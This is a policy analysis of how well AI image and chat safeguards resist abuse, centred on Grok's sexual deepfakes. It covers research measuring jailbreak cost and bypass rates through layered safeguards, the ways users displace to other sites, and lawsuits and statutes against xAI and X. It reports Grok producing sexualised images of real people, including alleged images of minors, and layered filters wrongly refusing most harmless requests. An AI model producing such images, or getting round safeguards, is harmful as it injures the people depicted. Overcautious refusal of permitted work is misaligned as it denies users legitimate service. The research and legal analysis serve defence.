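Another approach measures how much computation an attack needs. A test that allows ten tries gives the same score to a model that complies on the first try and one that complies on the tenth. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) instead adds up the arithmetic operations an attack requires. Processing text takes a model roughly 2NL operations, where N is its number of parameters and L is the length of the text in tokens. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore uses about 3.5 trillion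 operations for 250 tokens. The main result is the average computation an attacker has used by the point where half the forbidden requests have succeeded.

Measuring the computation each attack needed revealed differences that the success rates had hidden. Against one family of models, a compute-heavy attack needed 20 trillion operations for the smallest model and 400 trillion for one about 15 times its size. A lighter attack needed only 8 trillion for the smallest and 23 trillion for the largest, and within ten tries it still succeeded on 94 percent of requests to the largest. The larger model was much better protected only against the compute-heavy attack, which a sensible abuser would not choose. In a different model with extra safety training, the computation needed also varied about fivefold by subject, with cybercrime needing the least and harassment the most.

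But computation is a poor measure of what would stop a person. With the attacks that needed less computation, testing one model on 200 requests, with up to ten tries each, took half an hour to an hour on a single graphics card, or 9 to 18 seconds per request. An abuser would probably spend far longer learning the method, and might worry more about losing an account. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested only open models with at most 8 billion parameters and left out attacks adapted to a particular defence. Outsiders would struggle to apply the measure to commercial services, because leading companies rarely publish their models' sizes. Neither common measure covers image generators, cloned voices, contracts or identity checks.

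### What a second layer adds

Two controls that each let through 10 percent of forbidden requests together let through 1 percent if their failures are independent, and up to 10 percent if the same attack defeats both.

Most pairs of controls fall between these extremes. If two controls have bypass rates p₁ and p₂ on the same requests, the share that gets past both is p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)), where ρ is the correlation between their failures. When both rates are 10 percent, this simplifies to 1 percent plus ρ times 9 percent. A correlation of 0.2 gives 2.8 percent, and 0.5 gives 5.5 percent, so even a moderate correlation removes much of the benefit of adding a second control.

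In OpenAI's tests of Images 2.0, the prompt and image checks failed almost independently (the correlation between their failures was less than 0.1), probably because one examined the request and the other the picture. But OpenAI used a fixed set of prompts, and a persistent abuser could look for requests that defeat both checks.

Attacks can bypass layered safeguards more often than separate tests of each layer suggest. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, attacked seven safeguards around a small, older open model, first separately and then in combination. They predicted that a combination would fail only on requests where each of its layers had failed separately. In five of the six combinations, the bypass rate was 7 to 10 percentage points higher than predicted. The sixth included a separate classifier that blocked almost everything, which left too few failures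 for a useful comparison.

The number of layers was also a poor predictor of how well they worked. Four of the seven safeguards blocked 0, 0, 7 and 30 of 800 attack prompts, while the classifier blocked 786. The attack succeeded on 74 percent of requests with no safeguards, 3 percent with the classifier alone and 2.3 percent with all seven layers, and the difference between 3 and 2.3 percent could easily be chance. The classifier let through 19 percent of a different kind of attack, so its strength depended on the type of attack.

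Two safeguards can fail on the same requests without sharing a technical flaw. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that some forbidden requests were easier to get answered, whichever safeguard was in place. These differences between requests explained about 71 percent of the correlation between safeguards, excluding pairs that included the classifier. A provider might therefore gain more by training the model to handle the requests that most often get through than by adding another general filter.

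Layers can also add false positives. If two filters each wrongly block 1 percent of permitted requests, together they block almost 2 percent when their mistakes are independent and 1 percent when they make the same mistakes. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's test, the combined safeguards refused 83 percent of the harmless requests, which is more than the 60 percent predicted from the separate tests and almost certainly too many for a commercial service.

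Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give a more extreme example of this arithmetic. Ten protections that each fail one time in ten will all fail one time in ten billion if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if their failures are perfectly correlated. They argue that researchers should often prefer a less reliable protection that fails in different circumstances to a more reliable one that shares the weaknesses of existing protections. Their argument is about AI safety methods in general, but it also applies to filters.

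A limit on attempts makes a useful extra layer because it doesn't have to recognise what the filters missed.

### Where users go when a site closes

A low bypass rate at one company reduces total harm only if blocked users don't get the same result elsewhere. The best evidence concerns MrDeepfakes, a forum where users shared sexual deepfakes and traded custom ones. It closed in early May 2025 because it lost a service provider it depended on, according to CBS News' *AI-generated porn site Mr. Deepfakes shuts down*. The closure came a week after the US House of Representatives passed a bill against publishing such images.

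Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, measured what happened on three other sites. For each site, they combined activity in other categories of pornography to predict how the deepfake section would have developed without the two events. They then compared the prediction with the section's actual weekly activity until the end of September.

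| Site and section | Average weekly difference from the prediction |
|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | 737 more posts, 111 more newly active contributors |
| Website B, AI-generated images | 103 more posts, 11 more newly active contributors |
| 4chan, adult requests | 3,294 more posts |

Website B's separate sections for fakes and celebrities showed no significant change. Of 1,000 opening posts that researchers read on 4chan, 86 percent asked for a sexual deepfake. Most appeared to concern private individuals, such as wives, colleagues and classmates.

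Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the pressure mainly moved activity instead of reducing it. The evidence for the rise is fairly convincing, but the evidence for its cause is weaker. Activity on Website A began to exceed the prediction in mid-March, weeks before either event, and 4chan was offline for much of the second half of April. An improvement in AI tools could also increase deepfakes without affecting other pornography, and the comparison sections would not capture that.

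The size of the increase also suggests that displacement is only part of the explanation. By the count the study uses, MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts over about seven years, or roughly 130 a week. Website A alone gained more than five times that number. Unless MrDeepfakes had become much busier shortly before it closed, its former users can't account for most of the increase. The study gives good evidence that the closure did not stop deepfakes from spreading, but it can't show how many more there would have been if the site had stayed open.

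Displacement can also begin quickly. MrDeepfakes started a week after Reddit banned its main deepfake forum in 2018. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) notes that Civitai's ban on models of real people sent some of those models to Hugging Face, but most of the collection did not reappear there. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro review other research on banned online communities, which found that some bans reduced activity on the original site while others sent users to less visible places.

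These cases mostly concern places to share images or models, and none includes data on individuals moving from one service to another. Someone whom ChatGPT refuses might behave differently from a member of a deepfake forum, and no source tracked what users did after X blocked revealing edits on Grok's public account.

### Does the weakest model set the level of security?

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that an attacker refused by one model will probably try several others, so everyone's security depends heavily on the weakest models within reach. By its figures, an attacker free to choose would pay $58 to break Grok 4.5 rather than face the $14,000 search against Claude or GPT. Alternative tools for making sexual images are also easy to find. 404 Media reports research in which searches on Google, Yahoo and Bing each led to a tool for undressing people within the first 20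 results.

The opposing argument is that many abusers are not determined enough to look for another tool. During its nine-day surge, Grok's public account posted about 14 times as many images as in the previous nine days, and a large share were sexualised pictures of women. Other tools had existed for years, so it is unlikely that all these users had switched from one of them. Musk's promotion contributed, and some people were probably joining a fad, but that supports the point that a lot of abuse happened because it had become easy and visible. Hawkins and colleagues similarly attribute the rapid growth in deepfake models mainly to cheaper ways of adapting image generators.

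The requests on 4chan for strangers to make deepfakes suggest that, in 2025, the effort of finding and learning a tool still deterred some people from making their own. But an unskilled person can get around that obstacle by asking on the forum, where one skilled volunteer can serve many people.

How much each argument matters depends on the share of blocked users who move to another service. In a hypothetical market, five image services have 200 would-be abusers each. Four services block 99 percent of them, and the fifth blocks nobody. If no one moves, 208 of the 1,000 people get the image they want. If 30 percent of those blocked go to the fifth service, the number rises to about 446. If all of them do, the four strict services prevent nothing, and all 1,000 people get the image they want.

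The true share probably varies by harm. A man who impulsively wants to humiliate a colleague may give up after two refusals, while an organised fraud group will not. A persistent abuser can use almost any image generator, because even a mediocre fake can cause harm. For cyberattacks, the weakest model may be a poor substitute. In a simulated network attack run by government testers, the open-weight Kimi K3 got much less far than the most capable American models. Strict safeguards on the best models can therefore deny an attacker some help even when weaker models are freely available.

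In the example, improving the fifth service helps whichever argument is right. Once it also blocks 99 percent, 10 people will succeed if nobody moves, and about 49 if everyone who is blocked tries all five. That is about 200 fewer people in the first case and 950 fewer in the second. But this works only if the fifth option is a service, not a model that people have already downloaded.

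## Can laws and lawsuits make companies enforce their policies?

A service that attracts users by blocking less than its competitors has little commercial reason to change. The law can give it a reason in three ways, all of which are being tested on Grok: a government can treat false claims about safeguards as consumer deception, pass a statute that requires safeguards or the removal of images, or punish the user.

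### The Virginia and Oregon lawsuits

On 23 November 2026, Virginia and Oregon filed separate but coordinated lawsuits over Grok's sexualised images against SpaceX, X and Grok's developer, SpaceX Super Intelligence (formerly xAI). According to *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026), these are the first such suits by US states, and SpaceX had told investors in October that Virginia might sue.

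Both states rely on existing consumer protection laws. Federal law shields American websites from most claims over what their users post, but a claim about a company's own statements partly avoids that shield. The states also don't have to prove that any particular picture was illegal, only that the companies misled people about the product.

Oregon cites X's "zero tolerance" policy on child sexual exploitation and xAI's rules against it, according to *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026). Oregon and Virginia both cite X's January announcement that it had stopped the Grok account from editing real people into revealing clothing. Virginia calls the January statements "false, deceptive or misleading" because users could still make such images through Grok's app and website, according to *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized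 images made with AI* (Rankin, 2026).

The January announcement is the easier statement to test because it describes a technical measure. X can reply that the announcement mentioned only the Grok account. But a literally true statement can still mislead, so the outcome may depend largely on what an ordinary user would have understood.

A ban in a usage policy is weaker evidence because it prohibits conduct without specifying how often the company will stop it. Oregon argues that such rules led consumers to expect protection they didn't get. Baltimore, which sued in March, similarly treats the companies' written rules as deceptive in its *Complaint* (2026). If courts agree, companies will face consequences for publishing policies they don't enforce, which Klyman found they did not face in 2024.

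Virginia also relies on the company's instructions to Grok, which included "assume good intent" and a statement that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean that someone is underage. Virginia adds that xAI advertised that Grok would answer "spicy questions" that other systems reject. The advertising supports the claim that the weak safeguards were deliberate, but it may also help the defence, because a company that advertised fewer refusals can argue that it never promised strict safeguards.

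The table draws on the comparison by Popular AI (2026), in *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*.

| | Virginia | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | Misrepresented the safeguards and their enforcement; concealed risks | Misleading assurances; undisclosed known defects; inadequate safeguards |
| Orders sought | An end to the violations, restitution and return of gains | Permanent injunction and return of gains |
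| Maximum penalty per wilful violation | $2,500 | $25,000 |

Oregon's claim about inadequate safeguards could succeed even if the companies had promised nothing. The state argues that offering Grok in this condition was "unconscionable", which in consumer law roughly means grossly unfair. Oregon says Grok lacked four industry-standard protections: adequate testing before release, filters on prompts and outputs, independent evaluation, and monitoring of the methods people use to get around restrictions. The Reuters test in January supports the general point that Grok fell below industry standards, since three competitors refused requests that Grok carried out. Independent evaluation will be harder to present as standard, because few image services publish any.

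### What the states could win

The penalties depend on how the courts count violations. If a Virginia court found ten misleading statements and counted each once, the maximum would be $25,000, a trivial amount for SpaceX. If it counted one violation for each of a million account holders, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. Virginia's attorney general says he is seeking justice for "millions of Virginians" with X accounts, according to Duncan (2026), in *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok*. Oregon wants its court to count each misrepresentation, omission and unconscionable tactic separately.

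A court order could matter more than the money. An order that Grok must not undress real people would let the company choose how to prevent it. An order to install filters would be easier to check, but the company could comply with poor ones. According to the DC Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*, more than two dozen attorneys general had earlier also asked xAI to let every X user decide whether Grok could edit their content. That would protect many people without requiring a filter to infer who had consented, but it wouldn't help someone whose photograph a stranger had uploaded.

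The company says users broke its terms and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". It also says that it tightened its protections promptly and that classifiers screen every prompt and output. The claim that users circumvented safeguards conflicts with the January tests, in which plain requests succeeded, though it may describe some of the later abuse. The company's account of its protections is new and specific, and a court could check it against the company's records.

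No court has ruled on either state's claims. Popular AI reports that Virginia's investigators got inconsistent results from Grok shortly before the state sued. This suggests the safeguards now work some of the time, so the states may find it easier to prove that past statements were false than that current ones are.

### The incentive to promise less

If a company is liable only for false promises, it can avoid liability by improving its safeguards or by deleting the promise. Suppose a good filter would cost $20 million, deleting the promise would lose $3 million in sales, and breaking the promise would lead to a $50 million judgment. The company's cheapest way to avoid the judgment is to delete the promise.

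A company can also keep the promise but weaken its wording. In its November statement, SpaceX Super Intelligence says its protections are "designed to refuse" requests for explicit images of minors or real people. That is harder to disprove than a claim that the protections do refuse such requests. The statement also covers less than X's January announcement, which mentioned revealing clothing. Speechify goes further and discloses in its terms that it does not systematically review what users submit. Vaguer statements would leave customers and researchers with less to check, when many companies already disclose less than they did in 2024.

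Both states have claims that make this tactic less effective. Virginia alleges that the companies intentionally concealed risks, and Oregon alleges that they failed to disclose serious defects they knew about, so silence could also lead to liability. Oregon's claim about unconscionable safeguards doesn't depend on any promise. Suppose the company in the example faced a 50 percent chance of the same $50 million judgment for weak safeguards alone. Deleting the promise would then cost it $28 million on average, more than the $20 million filter. Business customers can also discourage the tactic by refusing to buy a model without firm assurances.

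A state can also discourage openness by using a company's reports as evidence against the company. Oregon points out that xAI and X sent 220,234 reports of suspected child exploitation to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in January 2026, up from 116,850 in December. The reports don't all concern Grok, and the increase could reflect better detection as well as more abuse. Federal law requires companies to report such material when they find it but not to search for it, so a company that expects its reports to be used this way has a reason to search less.

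### What the statutes demand

A statute can impose a duty on a company regardless of what it has promised. The statute may require a result, such as no nude images of real people, or a process, such as a risk assessment. Or it may require only that the company remove an image after someone complains.

| Rule | Main duty on companies | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Minnesota's nudification law | Do not let users make sexualised images of people without consent | Result |
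| EU AI Act amendment | Do not offer nudification apps | Result |
| EU Digital Services Act | Assess and reduce the risks of a very large platform | Process |
| EU and UK data protection law | Use personal data lawfully and build in safeguards | Process |
| UK Online Safety Act | Assess risks, take proportionate measures and remove illegal content | Process and removal |
| US Take It Down Act | Remove intimate images after a valid request | Removal |

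### The Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image, real or synthetic, without the person's consent. The ban took effect on 19 May 2025 and the duties for platforms on 19 May 2026, according to IAPP's *Take It Down Act how to comply as the FTC begins enforcement*. A platform that hosts users' content must now remove an image and its duplicates within 48 hours of a valid request. The penalty can reach $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026).

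The Act would have done little about the sexualised pictures that Grok's account posted in January. It defines intimate images as those showing nudity or sexually explicit conduct, which would probably exclude many of Grok's bikini pictures. Removal also depends on victims finding and reporting the images. Silverman reports that Oregon cites an estimate of 190 sexualised pictures a minute. At that rate, Grok's account would have posted roughly 550,000 in the 48 hours a platform has to remove a reported picture. The removal requirement also doesn't cover pictures that a user makes in private and never posts.

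The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026) opened a complaints website on the day the platform duties took effect. It has since sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, objecting that they appeared to give victims no way to request removal. A company could therefore address the objection by adding a form for removal requests, and this duty would not stop it from continuing to digitally undress people. The FTC also states in its template letter that the letter is not a formal finding of a violation.

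Seizing a site's domain goes further because it cuts off the tool or the images for everyone who uses that address. NCOSE, an advocacy group that campaigned for the TAKE IT DOWN Act, reports the first seizures under it in *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*. In September 2026, the FTC invited victims to report platforms that had ignored them for 48 hours, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*. The agency does not appear to have sued a platform under the Act yet.

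### Minnesota's ban

Minnesota went further than Congress. Since 1 August 2026, it has banned apps and websites that let users generate sexualised images of people without their consent, with penalties of $500,000 per violation, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps*. The law applies to the tool itself, so a victim doesn't have to find a picture first.

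Such a rule is expensive for an honest company too, because no filter is perfect. If a filter lets through 0.5 percent of forbidden requests, 1,000 attempts will produce about five violations, which would cost $2.5 million. A company might respond by refusing every edit of a person's clothing, including those for a swimwear shop, or by withdrawing its image editor from the state. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) criticises the law for reaching beyond nudify apps, but accepts that people have good reason to dislike those apps.

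Grok's developer sued to block the law, and the US Justice Department took its side. On 4 September, a federal judge refused to block it, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026). The refusal leaves the ban in force, but the ban could still fail a full constitutional challenge.

### British and European rules

Britain punishes the user at an earlier stage than the United States does. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has made it an offence in England and Wales to create or request an intimate deepfake of an adult without consent. The man who wants a sexual picture of his colleague could therefore commit a crime even if he never showed it to anyone. In December 2025, the government also announced plans to ban the creation or supply of nudification tools, which would extend responsibility to their developers.

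Under the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom, the British communications regulator, can fine a company that runs a platform up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue for breaking its duties. For a large company, that is a much bigger threat than a fixed penalty for each image. But Ofcom has to show that the company's measures were inadequate, which takes longer than finding one forbidden image.

The EU is adding a ban on nudifier apps to its AI Act, reportedly enforceable from December 2026 (Tech Jacks Solutions, 2026). The ban is too recent for there to be evidence of its effect. Its effect on Grok will depend largely on whether regulators treat a general image editor with weak safeguards as a nudifier app. If the ban covers only tools designed to undress people, a company could avoid it by offering many other kinds of edit.

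### What regulators have established about Grok

Regulators opened cases against Grok quickly but have been slower to reach conclusions. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*, published in May 2026, describes several inquiries and reports no findings from them. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission is examining whether X properly assessed the risks before launching Grok's image features in Europe. Ireland's Data Protection Commission is investigating whether X had a lawful basis for using people's data and carried out the required impact assessment. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, is asking similar questions.

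In January, Ofcom opened an investigation of X, and Canada's privacy commissioner widened an existing investigation of the company to cover Grok. Neither step is a finding that the company broke the law.

The data protection cases rest on a different legal theory from the American lawsuits. An edited photograph of an identifiable woman uses her personal data, so she may have rights over it even if the picture is synthetic and nobody publishes it. This could cover private edits in Grok's app, which a removal law doesn't cover. Regulators can also prove that a company skipped an impact assessment more easily than they can prove that its filter is inadequate, because the acceptable failure rate is open to argument. But a company can complete an assessment and still choose a weak filter.

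A civil court moved faster than the regulators, since the Amsterdam court's order against the undressing function came within months of the flood.

### xAI sues a user

Moon (2026) reports in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* that in July 2026 xAI sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children. Harrison Dupré calls the suit the first of its kind. The suit shows that xAI can trace at least some abusers and that breaking a usage policy can lead to a lawsuit as well as a closed account.

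A single lawsuit is a weak threat. If xAI sued one of the 839 users in the Delft study of Grok and won $100,000, the average cost would be about $119 per user. Publicity may make the risk feel larger, especially to people who use their real names. But a provider that relies on lawsuits must first detect the abuse, and if it can do that, it could usually have blocked the picture.

A woman in Wyoming who is suing the company alleges that her stepfather used Grok to generate about 7,000 sexually explicit images, according to Michigan Public (2026). She and the other plaintiffs want better safeguards as well as money. If the allegation is true, a limit on repeated violations could have prevented most of those images, whereas a judgment against the stepfather would have come only after he had made them all.

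Criminal cases depend on what companies tell investigators. According to Oregon's complaint, xAI has sent the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children more than 135,000 reports of suspected child exploitation since 2025, but fewer than 13,500 initially contained enough information for investigators to act on. A company that wants the police to pursue its users could start by including more information in those reports.

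Even when the police know who was responsible, the penalty may be light. A Pennsylvania mother told Silverman that a classmate had used an AI app to make sexualised videos of her daughter and four other girls. The authorities charged the boy with harassment and offered him a diversion programme, an alternative to ordinary prosecution. This is unlikely to deter others much, though it may be a sensible response to a teenager. Prosecuting a known culprit can also fail, as the acquittal in the Biden robocall case shows.

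### The same terms used against victims

To sue a user for breaking its policy, a company needs a contract that the user accepted. In August, a federal judge in California found that Grok's sign-up and chat screens did not give reasonably conspicuous notice of its terms, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*. The ruling concerned a clause about where users may sue, but a user accused of abuse could make the same argument about the rules on images. A company would fix this problem at little cost by making its sign-up screen clearer.

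xAI has also used its terms against people who say they are victims. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued the company in New York over sexual images that she says Grok made of her. xAI then sued her, arguing that its terms required her to bring the case in Texas, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*. In another dispute over where a case belongs, the company argued that users of X had accepted the terms by clicking "Got it" on a notice and continuing to use their accounts. The plaintiffs' lawyers replied that it had not shown which sign-up screen each of them saw, KQED reports.

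These arguments can delay a decision on the safeguards themselves. In September, a judge refused to pause or move a proposed class action by women whom Grok had depicted in sexual situations, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. Eight months after the surge in such images, the two sides were still disputing which court should hear the case.

### Evidence of an effect

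The clearest improvement in Grok's safeguards, X's block on revealing edits, came in January 2026, before most of this legal action began. The class action reported in Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026) dates from 23 January, nine days after X announced the block. StateScoop describes the block as a response to a class action, but if it means the same case, the lawsuit can't have caused the change.

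Pressure from governments is a more plausible cause. By 14 January, Indonesia and Malaysia had announced temporary blocks on Grok, and Ofcom had opened its investigation. A country that blocks a service immediately cuts off the company's users and revenue there, without waiting for a court to decide whether the company lied. But X also faced terrible publicity that week, and we can't tell from the timing alone whether the cause was government pressure or the publicity.

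The evidence on deepfake sites is less encouraging. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found that activity kept rising after the House passed the Take It Down Act. But their data end in September 2025, eight months before the law required platforms to remove images on request, so the study can't measure the effect of that requirement. Civitai cited new American and European laws when it banned models of real people, but payment companies were also pressing it to act.

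Minnesota's law allows a better test. Researchers could send the same permitted and forbidden requests to image services from Minnesota and from a neighbouring state, using their own photographs as the Reuters reporters did. If the services refused more of the forbidden requests in Minnesota, the law would probably be the reason. Any extra refusals of permitted requests there would show how much legitimate editing was lost. A company might apply the stricter rules everywhere, so the researchers would also need results from before 1 August. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.
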